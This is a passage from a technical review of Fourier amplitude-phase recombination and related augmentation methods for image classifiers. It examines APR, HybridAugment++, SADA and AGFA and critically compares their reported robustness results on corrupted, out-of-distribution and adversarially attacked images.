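The network also learns different things from the two methods. In APR-S, the amplitude still comes from an image of the right class, so it can still help predict the label. But the network can't rely on an exact match between an image's amplitude and its phase, or on any amplitude detail that the operations disturb. The usual explanation, that recombination forces a network to attend to phase, therefore fits APR-P much better than APR-S.

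Version a is also an altered image, so APR-S changes the phase as well as the amplitude. If version a is rotated, the object in the recombined image is rotated too. Some of the benefit of APR-S could therefore come from ordinary transformations such as rotation and shearing. Training on version a alone would measure this, but the paper does not include that control.

### The operations left out

Chen and colleagues exclude contrast, colour, brightness, sharpness and Cutout (which blanks out a square patch) because these may overlap with the test corruptions.

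However, APR-P reintroduces two of the excluded changes, brightness and contrast. An image's amplitudes fix its mean brightness and contrast, so a full swap gives each colour channel of the new image exactly the donor's mean and standard deviation before clipping. In the four-sample example, the donor [1, 7, 1, 1] and the result [7, 1, 1, 1] both have a mean of 2.5 and a variance of 6.75. APR-P doesn't break the rule against training on the test corruptions, because the new values come from ordinary training images rather than from a simulated corruption. But the network still sees many changes of brightness and contrast during training, so any gain on those two corruptions is weaker evidence that it has learned to use phase.

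### Combining the two

APR-SP uses both methods. APR-S needs only one image at a time and APR-P needs a batch, so the natural order is:

```
function APR_S(x):
    a = random_operations(x)
    b = random_operations(x)
    return inverse_FFT( amplitude(b) * exp(i * phase(a)) )

function APR_P(images):
    donors = random_shuffle(images)
    for each position k:
        new[k] = inverse_FFT( amplitude(donors[k])
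                              * exp(i * phase(images[k])) )
    return new

for each training step:
    images, labels = next_batch()        # flipped and cropped at random
    images = [ APR_S(x) for x in images ]
    images = APR_P(images)
    update the network on (images, labels)
```

Applied to every image like this, the first recombination is almost pointless. After APR-S, image i has the phase of its version a_i and the amplitude of its version b_i. APR-P keeps the phase and replaces the amplitude with that of image j, which is the amplitude of b_j:

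F⁻¹[ A(b_j) · e^(iP(a_i)) ]

APR-P would have produced the same image directly from a_i and b_j. The amplitude of b_i is gone, so the earlier exchange affects the result only through clipping and rounding. APR-S can contribute more than its random operations only if some of its output reaches the network without passing through APR-P.

How often training applies each step is therefore an important setting, but neither Chen and colleagues' paper nor their guide to the released code gives these rates. The paper also does not specify whether unaltered images stay in the batch. If they do, amplitude remains a clue to the label in that part of the training data. The guide describes APR-P as the default training method and APR-S as an option, and names the function for each (`mix_data` and `APRecombination`) so that other projects can reuse them.

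### Labels from phase or from amplitude

An image that combines the amplitude of one image with the phase of another could take either image's label. Chen and colleagues use the phase image's label and support this choice with an argument and an experiment.

The cosine wave for a given frequency is positive over some stripes of the image and negative over the others, so the real part of the Fourier coefficient measures the contrast between the two sets of stripes. The imaginary part does the same with the sine wave. Phase is the angle formed by these two contrasts. Chen and colleagues conclude from this that the phase spectrum contains all the stripe patterns, or templates, and can therefore help locate objects.

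This argument doesn't distinguish phase from amplitude. The templates are the same for every image, so they carry no information about any particular image, and the amplitude √(R² + I²) uses the same two contrasts as the phase. An explanation of why phase is special would have to start from the angle between the contrasts, but this argument covers only the contrasts.

The experiment is more informative. Chen and colleagues gave a ResNet-18 a second output layer, so that one layer predicted the label y_i of the phase image and the other the label y_j of the amplitude image. A weight λ between 0 and 1 set the balance:

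loss = λ · (loss of the phase output on y_i) + (1 − λ) · (loss of the amplitude output on y_j)

prediction = λ · (phase output) + (1 − λ) · (amplitude output)

At λ = 1, training is ordinary APR-P, and at λ = 0 the network learns only to predict the class of the image that supplied the amplitude. As λ rose, accuracy improved, most clearly on corrupted images, and the network became better at detecting images that belonged to none of its classes.

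All the networks trained on the same kind of swapped image and only the labels differed, so this is good evidence that the phase image's label is the better one to use. The reason is less clear, because the weight λ affects both what the network learns and how it combines its two outputs at test time. A low λ could do badly because it produces poor features, or only because it gives most of the weight to a weak amplitude output. Testing every network with its phase output alone would have separated these effects.

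Chen and colleagues regard the result as further proof of their corollaries about ordinary networks, which assume that such networks depend too much on amplitude, but no network in this experiment was trained in the ordinary way. If anything, the result counts against that assumption, since a network that naturally relied on amplitude should learn the donor's label easily.

### Exchanging fine detail

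APR treats all frequencies alike. Yucel, Cinbis and Duygulu (2023), in *HybridAugment++*, treat low and high frequencies differently, because earlier work had linked the label mainly to low frequencies and many failures of robustness to high ones. Their simpler method, HybridAugment, adds the fine detail of one image to the broad structure of another:

HybridAugment(x_i, x_j) = low(x_i) + high(x_j), with label y_i

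low(x) = x after a Gaussian blur, and high(x) = x − low(x)

HybridAugment combines the low frequencies of one image with the high frequencies of another. It separates them with a Gaussian blur, which replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbourhood. A Fourier transform can also separate them, but Yucel and colleagues found blurring faster and better in practice. An earlier method paired only images of the same class, while HybridAugment also pairs images of different classes. The combined image keeps the label of the low-frequency image. Using the label of the high-frequency image instead severely reduced performance.

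The blur is very light. It covers 3 by 3 pixels with a standard deviation of 0.5 pixels, which along each axis gives a pixel a weight of 0.787 and each neighbour 0.1065. For a horizontal or vertical wave that repeats every L pixels, the blur multiplies the strength by

G = 0.787 + 0.213 · cos(2π/L)

| Wave repeats every | Share kept in the low part | Share left in the high part |
|---|---|---|
| 16 pixels | 98% | 2% |
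| 8 pixels | 94% | 6% |
| 4 pixels | 79% | 21% |
| 2 pixels | 57% | 43% |

So the "low" part still contains most of the fine detail. Away from the borders, each Fourier coefficient of the new image is G · F_i + (1 − G) · F_j. This amounts to MixUp with a different mixing weight for each frequency and without mixing the labels. Adding two coefficients generally changes the phase as well as the amplitude, so HybridAugment doesn't preserve the content image's phase at high frequencies.

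Yucel and colleagues use the same blur on CIFAR and ImageNet. A wave that repeats every 8 pixels spans a quarter of a CIFAR image but only 1/28 of an ImageNet image 224 pixels wide, so the method alters much finer detail on ImageNet, relative to the size of the objects. They chose the blur by comparing clean accuracy and corruption error on the CIFAR datasets, so the corruption tests had some influence on the method. They accept that the best setting probably depends on the data. (They also call a stronger blur a "higher cut-off frequency", which reverses the usual meaning.)

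### Adding an amplitude swap

HybridAugment++ adds APR's exchange, but only in the low part. It uses three images:

new image = F⁻¹[ A(low(x_z)) · e^(iP(low(x_i))) ] + high(x_j), with label y_i

Image x_i supplies the label and the phase of the low-frequency part, x_z supplies that part's amplitude, and x_j supplies the fine detail. This follows the pseudocode of Yucel and colleagues, but their printed formula takes the amplitude from x_z without blurring it first.

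The single-image version starts from two randomly altered copies of one image and splits each into low- and high-frequency parts. It may then alter each low-frequency part twice more and exchange amplitude between the results. It then joins the low-frequency part of one copy to the high-frequency part of the other, choosing at random which copy supplies which part. These operations are much the same as in APR-S.

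Unlike the APR paper, this one gives the augmentation rates. The paired version runs on 60% of batches and includes the amplitude swap in 60% of those, so 36% of all batches get both changes, 24% get only new fine detail, and 40% are unchanged. The single-image version runs on half of the images, and the amplitude swap affects the finished image in 60% of those, or 30% of all images. The loss also always includes the original batch, so the network keeps training on images whose amplitude matches their phase.

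Yucel and colleagues report that the alternative, swapping amplitudes first and splitting the images afterwards, worked poorly. They say this is because phase can't be divided into frequency bands in any interpretable way, since the frequencies of the phase component are not well defined.

That explanation is hard to follow. Every phase belongs to a wave of known frequency, so selecting the phases of the low frequencies is no harder than selecting their amplitudes, which FDA already does. The inverse transform also produces an ordinary image, which a blur can split into low and high frequencies like any other.

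In fact the order makes no difference to the low part. Apart from its treatment of the borders, the blur multiplies each coefficient by G, which is a positive number here and so leaves the phase alone. The two orders give

swap, then blur: G · [ A(x_z) · e^(iP(x_i)) ]

blur, then swap: [ G · A(x_z) ] · e^(iP(x_i))

and these are equal. The difference has to come mainly from the high part. If the whole batch goes through the swap first, the fine detail comes from a recombined image, complete with the ripples that a mismatched amplitude and phase leave behind. Splitting first takes the fine detail from an undamaged photograph. That seems a better reason for the order than the published one, though nobody appears to have tested it by swapping first and then restoring clean fine detail.

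### What it costs to run

Papers disagree somewhat about how much computation these methods need. *Fourier-basis Functions to Bridge Augmentation Gap* (Vaish, Wang and Strisciuglio, 2024) describes APR and similar methods as computationally heavy because they calculate several Fourier transforms. Yucel and colleagues claim that HybridAugment, which needs only a blur, adds virtually no training overhead. Neither paper reports a measurement of the computation APR requires.

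A rough count suggests that APR-P's Fourier transforms add about 0.1% to the computation needed to train a ResNet-50. APR-P needs one forward and one inverse transform per colour channel, since each image's forward transform provides both its phase and its amplitude. For a 224 by 224 pixel image, that comes to about 24 million arithmetic operations, while one training pass of a ResNet-50 on the same image takes more than 20 billion. Running time may increase by more than 0.1%, especially if a slow processor prepares the images.

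Processing extra images adds far more computation than the Fourier transform does. Vaish and colleagues propose an alternative augmentation that skips the transform and adds a single random wave to each colour channel. It still doubles the computation of standard training and uses 1.62 times the memory, because the network processes a second copy of every image. In the same comparison, AugMix takes three times the computation of standard training, and AugMax, which searches for difficult combinations of operations, takes eight times. HybridAugment++ also trains on the original batch alongside the altered one, so it should roughly double the network's computation unless the batches are smaller.

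## Measured effects on corruptions, unfamiliar classes and attacks

Chen and colleagues reported that APR makes networks better at classifying damaged images, detecting images that belong to none of the known classes, and resisting deliberate attacks. They attributed all three improvements to the network depending less on amplitude. Their results on small damaged images have held up well. On ImageNet, later groups found smaller gains and, in one test, a clear loss of accuracy on ordinary images.

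### Corrupted CIFAR images

The first tests used CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-100-C. Chen and colleagues trained four network designs for 200 epochs (passes through the training set), with random flips and crops as the only other standard augmentation. The table gives the percentage of corrupted images each network misclassified.

| Network and test | Standard | AugMix | APR-P | APR-S | APR-SP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
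| All Convolutional Network, CIFAR-10-C | 30.8 | 15.0 | 21.5 | 14.8 | 11.5 |
| DenseNet, CIFAR-10-C | 30.7 | 12.7 | 20.3 | 12.3 | 10.3 |
| Wide ResNet, CIFAR-10-C | 26.9 | 11.2 | 18.3 | 10.6 | 9.1 |
| ResNeXt, CIFAR-10-C | 27.5 | 10.9 | 18.5 | 11.0 | 9.1 |
| Mean, CIFAR-10-C | 29.0 | 12.5 | 19.7 | 12.2 | 10.0 |
| Mean, CIFAR-100-C | 55.6 | 38.3 | 46.6 | 36.8 | 33.9 |

APR-SP had the lowest error with every network on both datasets. The averages for standard training are identical to those in the AugMix paper, so the comparison figures probably come from that paper rather than from retrained networks.

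Most of the gain comes from APR-S. On CIFAR-10-C, APR-S alone lowers error by 16.8 points, compared with 9.3 for APR-P alone. Adding APR-P to APR-S lowers error by only another 2.2 points. These results fit poorly with the usual explanation that the gain comes from stopping amplitude from predicting the label, because APR-P is the version that does this.

The random operations in APR-S may matter more than the recombination. AugMix uses much the same operations without exchanging amplitudes, and its average is only 0.3 points worse. The single-image version of HybridAugment is a closer comparison, because it uses the same kind of operations but exchanges fine detail instead of amplitude. With a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10-C, Yucel and colleagues list 25.4% error for standard training, 12.2% for this version and 9.9% for APR-S. HybridAugment therefore achieved about 85% of APR-S's improvement without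 exchanging amplitudes. This estimate is rough, since the two methods may also differ in how often training applies them.

Other groups got nearly the same CIFAR results. In *Domain Generalization with Vital Phase Augmentation*, Lee, Lee and Myung (2023) report that training a ResNet-18 with APR-SP reduced its error from 25.3% to 8.7% on CIFAR-10-C and from 51.3% to 31.5% on CIFAR-100-C. Yucel and colleagues report errors of 9.1% and 31.8% for the same network.

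Averaged over five networks, HybridAugment++ had an error of 8.9% on CIFAR-10-C, against 9.8% for APR-SP, and 31.5% on CIFAR-100-C, against 33.4%. Some of that lead could come from tuning the blur on these same datasets. The lead on CIFAR-10-C is larger when each method uses only pairs of images (14.5% against 19.1%).

### Accuracy on undamaged images

On CIFAR-10, APR-SP lowered the clean error of the four networks from 5.4% to 4.7% on average. CIFAR-100 is less straightforward. These are the clean accuracies that Yucel and colleagues list:

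| Network | Standard | APR-P | APR-S | APR-SP | HybridAugment++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All Convolutional Network | 74.9 | 74.8 | 75.3 | 75.2 | 75.2 |
| DenseNet | 71.4 | 71.5 | 75.8 | 75.6 | 75.9 |
| Wide ResNet | 72.1 | 70.4 | 76.2 | 76.8 | 76.0 |
| ResNeXt | 75.0 | 71.1 | 78.8 | 79.1 | 78.8 |
| ResNet-18 | 70.9 | 63.7 | 77.0 | 76.1 | 76.5 |

On CIFAR-100, APR-P alone lowered the ResNet-18's clean accuracy by 7.2 points and reduced its error on corrupted images by only 2.0 points. The paired version of HybridAugment++ lowered clean accuracy even more, to 61.9%. On CIFAR-10, however, APR-P raised the same network's clean accuracy from 92.2% to 94.9%. CIFAR-100 has ten times as many classes and only 500 training images for each, so amplitude may be more useful for telling classes apart there, or the swapped images may be too hard to learn from.

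The apparent gain from APR-SP on CIFAR-100 also depends on a weak baseline. A standard ResNet-18 reached 70.9% clean accuracy in the tests by Yucel and colleagues, who did no tuning, but 78.3% in those by Lee and colleagues and by Vaish and colleagues. When Lee and colleagues added APR-SP, clean accuracy fell from 78.3% to 76.7%.

### ImageNet-C by type of damage

Chen and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet for 100 epochs. Its mCE fell from 80.6 to 65.0, while clean error rose from 23.9% to 24.4%. The table lists the corruptions in order of improvement. The mCE and the table's figures are relative to AlexNet's error.

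| Corruption | Standard | AugMix | APR-P | APR-S | APR-SP | Change with APR-SP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impulse noise | 82 | 67 | 68 | 60 | 54 | −28 |
| Fog | 75 | 67 | 55 | 62 | 49 | −26 |
| Gaussian noise | 79 | 65 | 64 | 61 | 55 | −24 |
| Snow | 86 | 75 | 69 | 72 | 62 | −24 |
| Contrast | 79 | 58 | 58 | 70 | 57 | −22 |
| Shot noise | 80 | 66 | 68 | 64 | 61 | −19 |
| Frost | 81 | 72 | 69 | 67 | 62 | −19 |
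| Motion blur | 84 | 66 | 69 | 72 | 68 | −16 |
| Defocus blur | 82 | 70 | 70 | 73 | 68 | −14 |
| Brightness | 65 | 58 | 57 | 56 | 53 | −12 |
| JPEG compression | 80 | 69 | 72 | 71 | 69 | −11 |
| Elastic distortion | 91 | 79 | 85 | 83 | 83 | −8 |
| Pixelation | 77 | 69 | 66 | 79 | 70 | −7 |
| Glass blur | 90 | 80 | 89 | 87 | 84 | −6 |
| Zoom blur | 80 | 66 | 81 | 81 | 80 | 0 |
| Mean (mCE) | 80.6 | 68.4 | 69.3 | 70.5 | 65.0 | −15.6 |

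APR-SP does much better than AugMix on noise and weather, but AugMix does better on glass blur, motion blur, elastic distortion and zoom blur, the last by 14 points.

APR-P beats APR-S by 12 points on the contrast corruption and by 7 on fog, which also reduces contrast. This is expected if the network benefits from the varied contrast that full swaps provide, but APR-P should then also do better on brightness, and it does not.

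Adding APR-SP also lowered the mCE of DeepAugment, which distorts training images by running them through image-to-image networks, from 63.1 to 57.5. Yucel and colleagues found a smaller reduction, from 62.0 to 59.1.

Both papers also include heat maps of the image regions that most influenced a prediction. Chen and colleagues' maps for the APR-SP network highlight the object even in heavy fog, but Yucel and colleagues' maps for an APR network highlight the wrong regions under fog, noise and motion blur. Both sets of images were hand-picked, so they can't settle whether APR keeps a network focused on the object in corrupted images.

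### Four scores for APR-SP

Four papers give an ImageNet-C score for a ResNet-50 trained with APR-SP, and no two agree.

| Source | Standard mCE | APR-SP mCE | AugMix mCE | APR-SP clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | 80.6 | 65.0 | 68.4 | 75.6 |
| Lee and colleagues | 80.6 | 67.4 | 68.4 | 75.6 |
| Yucel and colleagues | 80.6 | 68.9 | 68.4 | 75.6 |
| Vaish and colleagues | 76.7 | 72.7 | 72.0 | 71.9 |

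The first three rows probably describe the same network. Lee et al. and Yucel et al. used published weights where they could, and their clean accuracy for APR-SP matches the original to the decimal. But the scores for individual corruptions differ, with JPEG compression at 69, 63 and 72 in the three papers. If the network is the same, the difference must come from the testing, such as how each group prepared or resized the corrupted images. Alternatively, the released weights may come from a different training run than the published result.

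Standard ResNet-50 has the same problem. Its mCE is 76.7 in the original benchmark paper and 80.6 in the first three papers here, with the same clean error of 23.9%. The mCE can therefore differ by about four points with no visible change in the classifier. This discrepancy also makes the comparison with AugMix in the second and third rows unreliable, because the AugMix score of 68.4 is unchanged from paper to paper while the APR-SP score is new.

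The fourth row comes from a separate experiment, in which Vaish and colleagues trained from scratch for 90 epochs and clean accuracy fell from 75.6% to 71.9%. The original network trained for ten more epochs and lost no clean accuracy, but ten epochs are unlikely to explain the difference. A more likely cause is a difference in how often the two experiments recombined images, which neither reported. A network trained only on recombined images, for instance, would be less well prepared for normal ones.

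Even so, APR-SP raised average accuracy on ImageNet-C's corrupted images from 39.2% to 42.9% in this test, and the gap between clean and corrupted accuracy shrank from 36.4 points to 29.0. AugMix did slightly better, but with twice as many training epochs.

Vaish and colleagues also ran both networks on five other versions of ImageNet:

| Test | Measure | Standard | APR-SP |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-C̄, a second set of corruptions | mCE, lower is better | 79.4 | 72.5 |
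| ImageNet-3DCC, corruptions that use the scene's 3D geometry | mCE, lower is better | 76.1 | 78.4 |
| ImageNet-R, artworks and other renditions | accuracy | 36.2 | 34.9 |
| ImageNet-v2, newly collected photographs | accuracy | 70.8 | 67.2 |
| ImageNet-P, gradually changing images | rate of changed predictions, lower is better | 58.0 | 60.2 |
| ImageNet-P, gradually changing images | change in the top five predictions, lower is better | 78.4 | 75.4 |

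ImageNet-R is the most informative of these because it contains familiar objects in unfamiliar styles, where a network that relies less on style should do better. The APR-SP network's accuracy on it instead fell by 1.3 points, though its accuracy on ordinary new photographs fell by 3.6 points. A better-trained APR-SP network might have shown a gain on ImageNet-R.

### HybridAugment++ on ImageNet and with a transformer

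With a ResNet-50, HybridAugment++ scored 67.3 mCE with a clean error of 23.7%. Both figures are better than those for APR-SP in the same table (68.9 and 24.4%), but the mCE is worse than the 65.0 that Chen and colleagues published. A stronger blur lowered the mCE to 65.8 but raised clean error to 25.5%. On ImageNet-C̄, the stronger blur increased the error, and APR-SP beat HybridAugment++ by 0.1 points.

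Yucel and colleagues also trained Swin-Tiny, a small vision transformer. HybridAugment++ lowered its mCE from 59.5 to 54.8 and its clean accuracy from 81.2% to 80.6%. Error fell on all 15 corruptions, most on impulse noise (from 53 to 42) and by only a point each on fog and zoom blur. The 4.7-point improvement in mCE is about a third of what the method achieved with ResNet-50, but the transformer started from a much better score. Without any special augmentation, its mCE was already lower than that of every ResNet-50 in the paper trained without DeepAugment.

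### Sensitivity to single frequencies

A Fourier sensitivity heatmap shows which frequencies cause a network to make the most errors when added to an image. Chen and colleagues added each wave in a 33 by 33 grid separately to 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images, at the same overall strength, and measured the error of a Wide ResNet. Each square of the heatmap gives the error for one wave, with low frequencies in the centre.

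The standard network had low error only at the lowest frequencies, and its error exceeded 80% at high frequencies. APR-P reduced the error across the whole map, especially at low and intermediate frequencies. APR-S reduced it most at high frequencies but left the network sensitive to intermediate ones. Using both left only a weak sensitivity to intermediate frequencies.

These maps test amplitude and phase together, because adding a wave to an image, like adding noise, changes both. The phase shifts most where the image's own wave is weak. A network that is robust at high frequencies, where most waves are weak, has therefore learned to ignore both the amplitude and the phase of the disturbed wave.

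The pattern for standard training may not apply to larger images either. In Vaish and colleagues' ImageNet heatmaps, an ordinary ResNet-18 was sensitive at both low and fairly high frequencies.

### Images from unfamiliar classes

A classifier assigns every image to one of its known classes, even an image that belongs to none of them. Its confidence, the highest probability it gives to any class, should ideally be low for such an image. The usual score is AUROC, the chance that the classifier's confidence is higher for a random familiar image than for a random unfamiliar one. Random guessing gives 50% and perfect separation gives 100%.

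Chen and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and took unfamiliar images from six other datasets: house numbers (SVHN), two versions each of LSUN scenes and ImageNet objects, and CIFAR-100.

| Training | SVHN | CIFAR-100 | Mean of six sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 88.6 | 85.8 | 88.1 |
| Cutout | 93.6 | 86.4 | 91.0 |
| MixUp | 78.1 | 74.9 | 77.8 |
| APR-S | 90.4 | 86.8 | 91.3 |
| APR-P | 98.1 | 88.9 | 93.1 |
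| CSI | 96.5 | 90.5 | 94.0 |
| APR-SP | 97.7 | 89.5 | 94.7 |

APR-SP narrowly beat CSI, a more elaborate training method designed for this task. APR-SP's gain was smallest on CIFAR-100, where CSI stayed ahead and the images look most like CIFAR-10's. Exchanging fine detail between images helps much less. In the test by Yucel and colleagues, the paired version of HybridAugment averaged 89.0 and did worse than standard training on SVHN, while HybridAugment++ averaged 94.2.

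A second test used ImageNet-O, a set of 2,000 images from classes outside the usual 1,000. APR-SP raised the AUROC of a ResNet-50 from 40.9 to 62.3. The starting score, below 50, means the standard network tended to assign higher confidence to unfamiliar images than to familiar ones. This is partly because the makers of ImageNet-O selected images that an ordinary ResNet-50 had confidently assigned to a known class. A ResNet-50 trained differently would make fewer of those particular mistakes, so some of the 21-point gain probably has nothing to do with amplitude.

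### Deliberate attacks

AutoAttack is a set of strong attacks that search for small pixel changes that make a network misclassify an image. In the CIFAR-10 test, each colour value could change by at most 8 out of 255. In this test, Chen and colleagues used APR only in combination with adversarial training, which trains the network on images altered to raise its loss.

| Training of ResNet-18 | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
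|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 83.3 | 43.2 |
| with Cutout | 81.3 | 41.6 |
| with APR-P | 85.3 | 44.1 |
| with APR-S | 83.5 | 45.0 |
| with APR-SP | 84.3 | 45.7 |

The gain of 2.5 points is modest, and adversarial training still supplies nearly all of the protection. The table gives no spread across repeated runs, but Yucel and colleagues list a similar 45.4% for APR-SP. They also list 46.0% for HybridAugment++, whose clean accuracy was lower at 82.8%.

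Yucel and colleagues also attacked ImageNet networks trained without adversarial training, changing pixel values by at most 1 out of 255. Accuracy was 51.0% for the standard network, 54.2% for APR-SP and 56.4% for HybridAugment++. These accuracies are surprisingly high for undefended networks, so the attack may have been weaker than its stated size suggests.

### One cause or several

Chen and colleagues propose that a network's dependence on amplitude causes both its errors on corrupted images and its overconfidence about unfamiliar classes. Corruptions, they argue, change the high-frequency amplitudes a lot and the phases very little, so the network fails on images that people find easy. Unfamiliar objects have different shapes from familiar ones but may have similar amplitudes, so the network mistakes them for familiar ones.

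The evidence for the second half of this argument is a two-dimensional map on which the amplitude spectra of 1,000 CIFAR-100 images overlap with those of CIFAR-10 images. No similar plot was made for phase, so there is no evidence that phase would have separated the two groups any better.

Corruptions do change phase. Lee and colleagues found that most of the phases of an ImageNet image changed noticeably after corruption, averaged over all corruption types at medium severity.

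The results for individual corruptions only partly fit the theory. Zoom blur, glass blur and elastic distortion displace edges, which alters phase, and they are among the corruptions on which performance improved least. Performance on lower contrast, which weakens every wave equally without changing phase, improved by 22 points. The noise results don't fit. Noise scrambles the phases of weak waves, yet performance on the three kinds of noise improved by 19 to 28 points, more than on defocus blur, which mostly affects amplitude. However, blur also destroys detail, which limits what any training method can recover. A simpler explanation for the noise results is that recombined images are full of ripples and faint false texture, so the network learns to ignore them.

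Different augmentations work best for the two problems, which is also evidence against a single cause. On CIFAR-10, APR-S is far better than APR-P against corruption, but APR-P is better at spotting unfamiliar classes. Other augmentations improve one result and worsen the other. MixUp reduced CIFAR-10-C error from 29.0% to 23.5% but lowered the AUROC for spotting unfamiliar classes by ten points. Cutout raised the AUROC by three points but increased the corruption error to 30.2%. MixUp may lower the AUROC because it trains on blended labels, which affect confidence directly. If so, overconfidence has at least one cause besides amplitude.

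In *A Flat Minima Perspective on Understanding Augmentations and Model Robustness*, Yoo and Yoon (2025) propose a rival theory that doesn't involve amplitude or phase. They argue that an augmentation gives broad robustness when many of its altered images lie close to the originals, because training then settles on weights that can change slightly without raising the loss much. On CIFAR-100, they found that AugMix produces many such images, while two methods that restyle images with neural networks produce almost none.

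The theory was developed without testing APR, but it suggests that APR-S should be more robust than APR-P because its images stay closer to the originals. APR-S is more robust on the CIFAR corruption tests and under AutoAttack, but APR-P leads by 1.2 points on ImageNet-C, and APR-S is no better at detecting unfamiliar classes. Neither theory explains all of these results. APR probably helps in several ways at once, by varying contrast, teaching models to tolerate false texture and, in APR-S, applying random operations.

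### APR among current methods

Recent robustness papers tend to leave APR out of their comparisons, so its current rank has to be inferred. *Suppress and Diversify* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) reports the same baseline mCE of 76.7 for ResNet-50 as Vaish and colleagues, which allows a rough comparison.

| ResNet-50 training | mCE | Clean accuracy | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| AugMix | 72.8 | 76.2 | Yang and colleagues |
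| APR-SP | 72.7 | 71.9 | Vaish and colleagues |
| MixUp | 71.7 | 76.7 | Yang and colleagues |
| TrivialAugment | 70.3 | 76.7 | Yang and colleagues |
| Modern training recipe | 66.5 | 80.7 | Yang and colleagues |
| PRIME | 64.9 | 72.1 | Vaish and colleagues |

On these figures, APR-SP performs about as well as AugMix and much worse than the best methods. TrivialAugment applies one random operation per image, and some of its operations overlap with the test corruptions. The modern recipe combines stronger augmentation with better optimisation. PRIME combines random changes to an image's frequencies, geometry and colours.

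That table uses the weak APR-SP network, though, and a fairer test puts the method closer to PRIME. When Lee and colleagues trained both with identical settings on 100 ImageNet classes, PRIME had the lower mCE (60.9 against 65.4), but APR-SP had the higher clean accuracy (82.2% against 80.2%). On the CIFAR datasets, APR-SP had slightly less corruption error than PRIME. According to *Stylized Synthetic Augmentation further improves Corruption Robustness* (2025), NoisyMix, which adds noise and image mixing to AugMix, now leads the public RobustBench ranking for corrupted CIFAR images.

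*Interleaved Noise Injection Improves Clean, Corrupted, and OOD Performance* (Wiemann, Melchior and Saydjari, 2026) found almost no benefit on CIFAR-100-C from VIPAug, a method by Lee and colleagues that takes its new amplitudes from APR-SP and also disturbs the phases. VIPAug had 52.4% error, compared with 52.6% for the baseline and 36.9% for AugMix. Lee and colleagues had reported 31.2% for VIPAug, and different networks and optimisers can hardly explain a 21-point gap. Wiemann and colleagues describe VIPAug only as a method that introduces phase shifts, so they may have left out the amplitude recombination, which had supplied almost all of the original gain.

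## Adversarial and gradient-guided changes to amplitude

FDA, FACT and APR choose amplitudes without regard to the network they are training. A random donor may alter frequencies that already have no effect on the network's predictions and miss the ones that cause its mistakes. Zhang, Chao and colleagues (2022) argue in *When Neural Networks Fail to Generalize?* that random changes therefore need many altered images to cover a network's weak points, which slows training. The alternative is to search for the amplitudes that most harm the network's predictions and train on those.

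### Searching for the worst amplitude

Adversarial training on amplitude has two nested steps:

minimise over network weights: the average over training images of [ maximise over allowed amplitudes A: loss( F⁻¹[ A · e^(iP) ], y ) ]

P and y are the image's own phase and label. In practice, training alternates between searching for a harmful amplitude with the network fixed and updating the network on the resulting image.

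The search needs limits, because without them it could set every amplitude except the zero-frequency one to zero, which would turn any image into a uniform grey that no network could classify. Much of the difference between the methods is in which amplitude changes they allow.

Most searches follow the gradient of the loss. With the phase fixed, an image is a sum of waves in fixed positions, so the gradient for one amplitude measures how the loss changes when that wave gets slightly stronger. To raise the loss, a search strengthens waves with positive gradients and weakens those with negative ones. One forward and one backward pass through the network gives the gradient at every frequency.

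Ordinary adversarial changes to pixels must be almost invisible, so they add little variety to the training images. Changes to amplitude can be much larger if the phase preserves the content that determines the label.

### Gradient steps on each amplitude

Spectral Adversarial Data Augmentation (SADA), by Zhang and colleagues, is a method for training on a single source domain. It first trains a network normally, then makes a Fourier sensitivity heatmap, which records the network's error rate M(u, v) when the wave at frequency (u, v) is added to the training images. Yin and colleagues, who proposed this kind of test in 2019, gave every wave the same strength, but SADA gives each wave the training images' average amplitude at that frequency.

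SADA then multiplies each amplitude of an image by a random factor between 0.8 and 1.2 and takes up to five steps of the form

new A = A · [ 1 + 0.08 · M · sign(gradient) ]

If the network always fails at a given frequency, M is 1 and each step changes that amplitude by 8%. After five steps in the same direction, the amplitude can be as low as 53% or as high as 176% of its original value. Where M is close to zero, the amplitude hardly moves from its random start. The search stops as soon as the network's prediction changes, so it doesn't make the image harder than necessary. Training uses three altered copies of each image and penalises differences between the predictions for the copies and the original.

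On digit images, networks with a lower average M were more accurate on new domains. This link disappeared when the added waves all had equal strength. The maps also show that networks are most sensitive at low frequencies, though this is partly because the added waves are far stronger there.

The table gives the accuracies that Zhang and colleagues report. The digit networks trained only on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and the PACS figure is an average over the four possible source domains. L2D is an earlier method that learns to vary an image's style.

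| Training | Digits | PACS | CIFAR-10-C, highest severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 49.29 | 46.09 | 54.08 |
| AugMix | 72.45 | 62.47 | 75.28 |
| L2D | 74.45 | 64.74 | 72.88 |
| SADA | 76.56 | 65.71 | 77.33 |

SADA scores one to two points higher than the best earlier method. The ablation makes its effect look much larger because removing SADA also reduces the number of altered copies. The ablation starts from a version with two SADA copies and one AugMix copy of each digit image, which scores 76.38. Removing the SADA copies leaves only one altered copy and lowers the score on each test set by about 20 points. The number of copies matters a great deal, since two SADA copies alone score 69.46 and three score 76.56. AugMix scores 72.45 in the main comparison, so SADA's advantage over it is closer to four points.

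Zhang and colleagues also replaced the gradient steps with random changes to the spectrum, and accuracy fell. The random changes had a strength of 0.2, the same as SADA's starting noise, while the gradient steps can raise an amplitude by up to 76%. The guided images may therefore have worked better because their changes were larger. A fair control would use random changes of the same size as the guided ones.

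### Generating amplitudes that divide classifiers

AGFA (Adversarial Generation of Fourier Amplitude), the method by Kim and colleagues, trains a second network to produce harmful amplitudes. It starts from a bound that Ben-David and colleagues proved for domain adaptation. For any classifier h,

e_T(h) ≤ e_S(h) + max | d_S(h₁, h₂) − d_T(h₁, h₂) | + e*

Here e_S and e_T are the error rates on the source and target domains, and d_S and d_T are the shares of images in those domains on which two classifiers disagree. The maximum runs over all pairs of classifiers under consideration. The last term, e*, is the lowest total error on both domains that a single classifier could achieve.

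If we consider only classifiers with small source errors that rarely disagree on the source, e_S and d_S almost vanish. The remaining terms are e* and the largest disagreement between two such classifiers on target images. In domain adaptation, training can reduce this disagreement directly. Domain generalization has no target images, so AGFA generates a target domain on which the classifiers disagree as much as possible, then trains the network to remove the disagreement.

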